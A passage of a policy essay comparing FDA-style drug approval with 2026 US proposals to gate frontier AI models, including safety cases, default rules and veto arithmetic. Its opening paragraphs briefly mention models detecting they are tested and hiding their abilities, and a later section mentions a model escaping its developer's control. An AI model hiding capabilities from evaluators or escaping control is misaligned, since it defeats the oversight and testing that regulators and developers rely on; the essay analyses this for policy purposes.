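These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Companies admit that a model may detect that it is being tested. Criminals also choose their requests deliberately and will keep trying until one works.

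Where counting doesn't work, *Certified Safe* would accept something like the safety cases OpenAI now favours. In a safety case, the developer divides a broad claim, such as "this model cannot help someone build a biological weapon", into smaller ones and supports each with tests or earlier research. One proposal is to put a probability on each small claim and combine them. If a safety case needs ten claims to be true and each is 99.7% likely, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is false.

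The calculation also assumes that the claims fail independently, but they may not. A model that hides its abilities would undermine every claim that relies on testing what it can do.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. The FAA allows a commercial rocket launch only if the expected number of casualties is no more than 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. *Certified Safe* suggests that no one can calculate such a figure for AI, but that a regulator may not strictly need one. The regulator could instead set a ceiling on clearly unacceptable risks and require developers to reduce the rest as far as is reasonably practicable.

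Carpenter and Ezell would let the evidence and the rules develop together. The FDA's standards took decades to mature, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and the agency learned to accept early signs of benefit such as shrinking tumours. AI regulators could begin with reporting and testing rules and move to requiring approval once the tests were good enough. Carpenter and Ezell recognise a flaw in this plan, which is that drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and an AI disaster might be impossible to recover from.

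The thalidomide case suggests that a regulator can be useful even with crude tests, since Frances Kelsey held the drug back without any evidence that it caused birth defects. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a model because its developer had not shown that it was safe, even without a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk. But Merrell could have run a better study, whereas an AI developer might not know what study would be good enough. Unless the regulator can describe evidence that would satisfy it, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban.

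### The proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several gates this year, and they differ mainly in what happens when the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Trigger | Standard | Default rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Release, or redeployment after substantial changes | NSA recommendations on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Model waits for the review, but proceeds if the government misses its deadline | Commerce Department, with the NSA as reviewer |
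| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce sees a near-term danger | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Model proceeds | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | Undecided | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce finds a danger in development, internal use or release | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Model proceeds | Commerce, by emergency order |
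| AI Kill Switch Act | A catastrophic incident | Incidents that the bill specifies | System keeps running | Homeland Security Department |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release | Rules of a new federal department | Model waits | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to its model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to review them and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release it.

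The bill therefore closely resembles the 1938 drug law and has the same weakness. A developer with a doubtful model would benefit from anything that slowed the reviewers, and an agency with too few experts would accidentally allow models to be released. The IND has a similar default, but a drug that gets through it reaches only a few closely watched volunteers.

Anthropic has privately shared its draft bill with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. As Baker Botts describes the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. To block one, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend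 the model.

The drug system puts the burden of proof on the company, while Anthropic's draft puts it on the government. That would protect developers from directives like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, but it would also make many dangerous models hard to stop. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. After the Hugging Face attack, officials would have had to convince a judge that the next attack could cause harm on that scale.

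The Senate draft came from talks between Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would apply to the most advanced models and override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators have published no text.

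The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, is the most moderate of the bills that would clearly apply to what a developer does internally. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would have an emergency power to suspend a model's development, internal use or release. This resembles a clinical hold on a trial already under way. The secretary would have to know about the danger in time, so the bill's requirements for incident reports and independent audits matter as much as the emergency power.

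The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order them to do so after certain catastrophes. Such an order would limit the damage from a disaster but could not prevent the first disaster, and it might not reach copies of a model outside the company's control.

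Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a system much closer to the FDA's. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require developers of advanced models to get government authorisation to work on them and approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version generally covers models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*.

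The bill also goes well beyond the FDA. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers would have to stop training advanced models, and could not deploy unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had its safety rules. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make superintelligence illegal. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to speed up AI research among the criteria that define it, and Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models for that. Depending on how a court combined the criteria, the ban might cover products people use today.

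### Objections and replies

Critics of approval regulation expect delay, as critics of the 1962 drug law did. A 60-day review would take up most of the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could submit its next model while still selling the last one, so it might release just as many models, each two months later. The wait would harm some users. Every week without a tool like GPT-6 Cyber gives attackers more time to find software flaws before defenders do. A regulator could let vetted defenders use a model during the review, much as patients receive unapproved drugs in trials.

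Paperwork also tends to favour large companies, which can afford the staff to do it. *Certified Safe* treats this as a minor problem, because only companies that spend enormous sums on training would cross the threshold, and the government could subsidise the smaller ones. Critics could draw a stronger argument from Carpenter and Ezell, who suspect that approval regulation works partly because the regulator has few companies to watch. If so, an AI regulator might come to prefer an industry with few developers and write its rules accordingly.

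Officials might also use a licence to punish companies they dislike, a danger Londoño of the Cato Institute saw in the June order. Supporters of a statutory gate can reply that the government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without a licensing law. They can add that a published standard, written reasons and a right to go to court would give officials less freedom than they have now. The Senate draft includes a court challenge, and Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order. Neither would remove the influence of political appointees, as the FDA's troubles this year show.

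*Certified Safe* leaves open whether an AI agency could hire enough specialists, but the agency would not need a large number of them. US agencies had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for medical products, and the FDA oversaw about 30,000 of them. By contrast, an AI agency would review only a few models at a time, and CAISI already has some of the necessary staff.

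Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot do the job instead because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. OpenAI also supports a government role and has asked for compulsory testing by CAISI, but a compulsory test becomes a gate only if somebody can act on a bad result.

An American gate would not bind foreign developers, and people can download their models. Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill to keep Chinese models with published weights off government devices, but it would not cover other computers. Critics also argue that slowing American companies would help their foreign rivals, and *Certified Safe* treats the effect on America's lead as one of its deep problems. Supporters can answer that American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, build many of the most capable models, so an American rule would cover a large part of the danger.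 But the case for a strict gate would weaken if foreign models caught up.

For American developers who publish their weights, the objection is an argument for a gate. The FDA can take a drug off the market if it turns out to be harmful, but nobody can withdraw weights from thousands of private computers, so only a review before publication could work.

Some libertarian writers would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation instead of a gate. Carpenter and Ezell reply that a country can use both, since drug companies face the FDA and the courts. Two current proposals would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the people responsible. Lawsuits work best when a company can pay for the harm it causes, so they are poorly suited to the disasters a gate would be meant to prevent.

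### What Congress may do next

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. The American AI Security Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were in committee. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

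The new Congress will be friendlier to them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive legislation, and Cruz told reporters he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risks, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

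President Trump can still veto a bill, and his June order ruled out mandatory licensing. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass one.

Given these numbers, an emergency power has better prospects than a licence. A Republican wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the Act to expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed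 to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.
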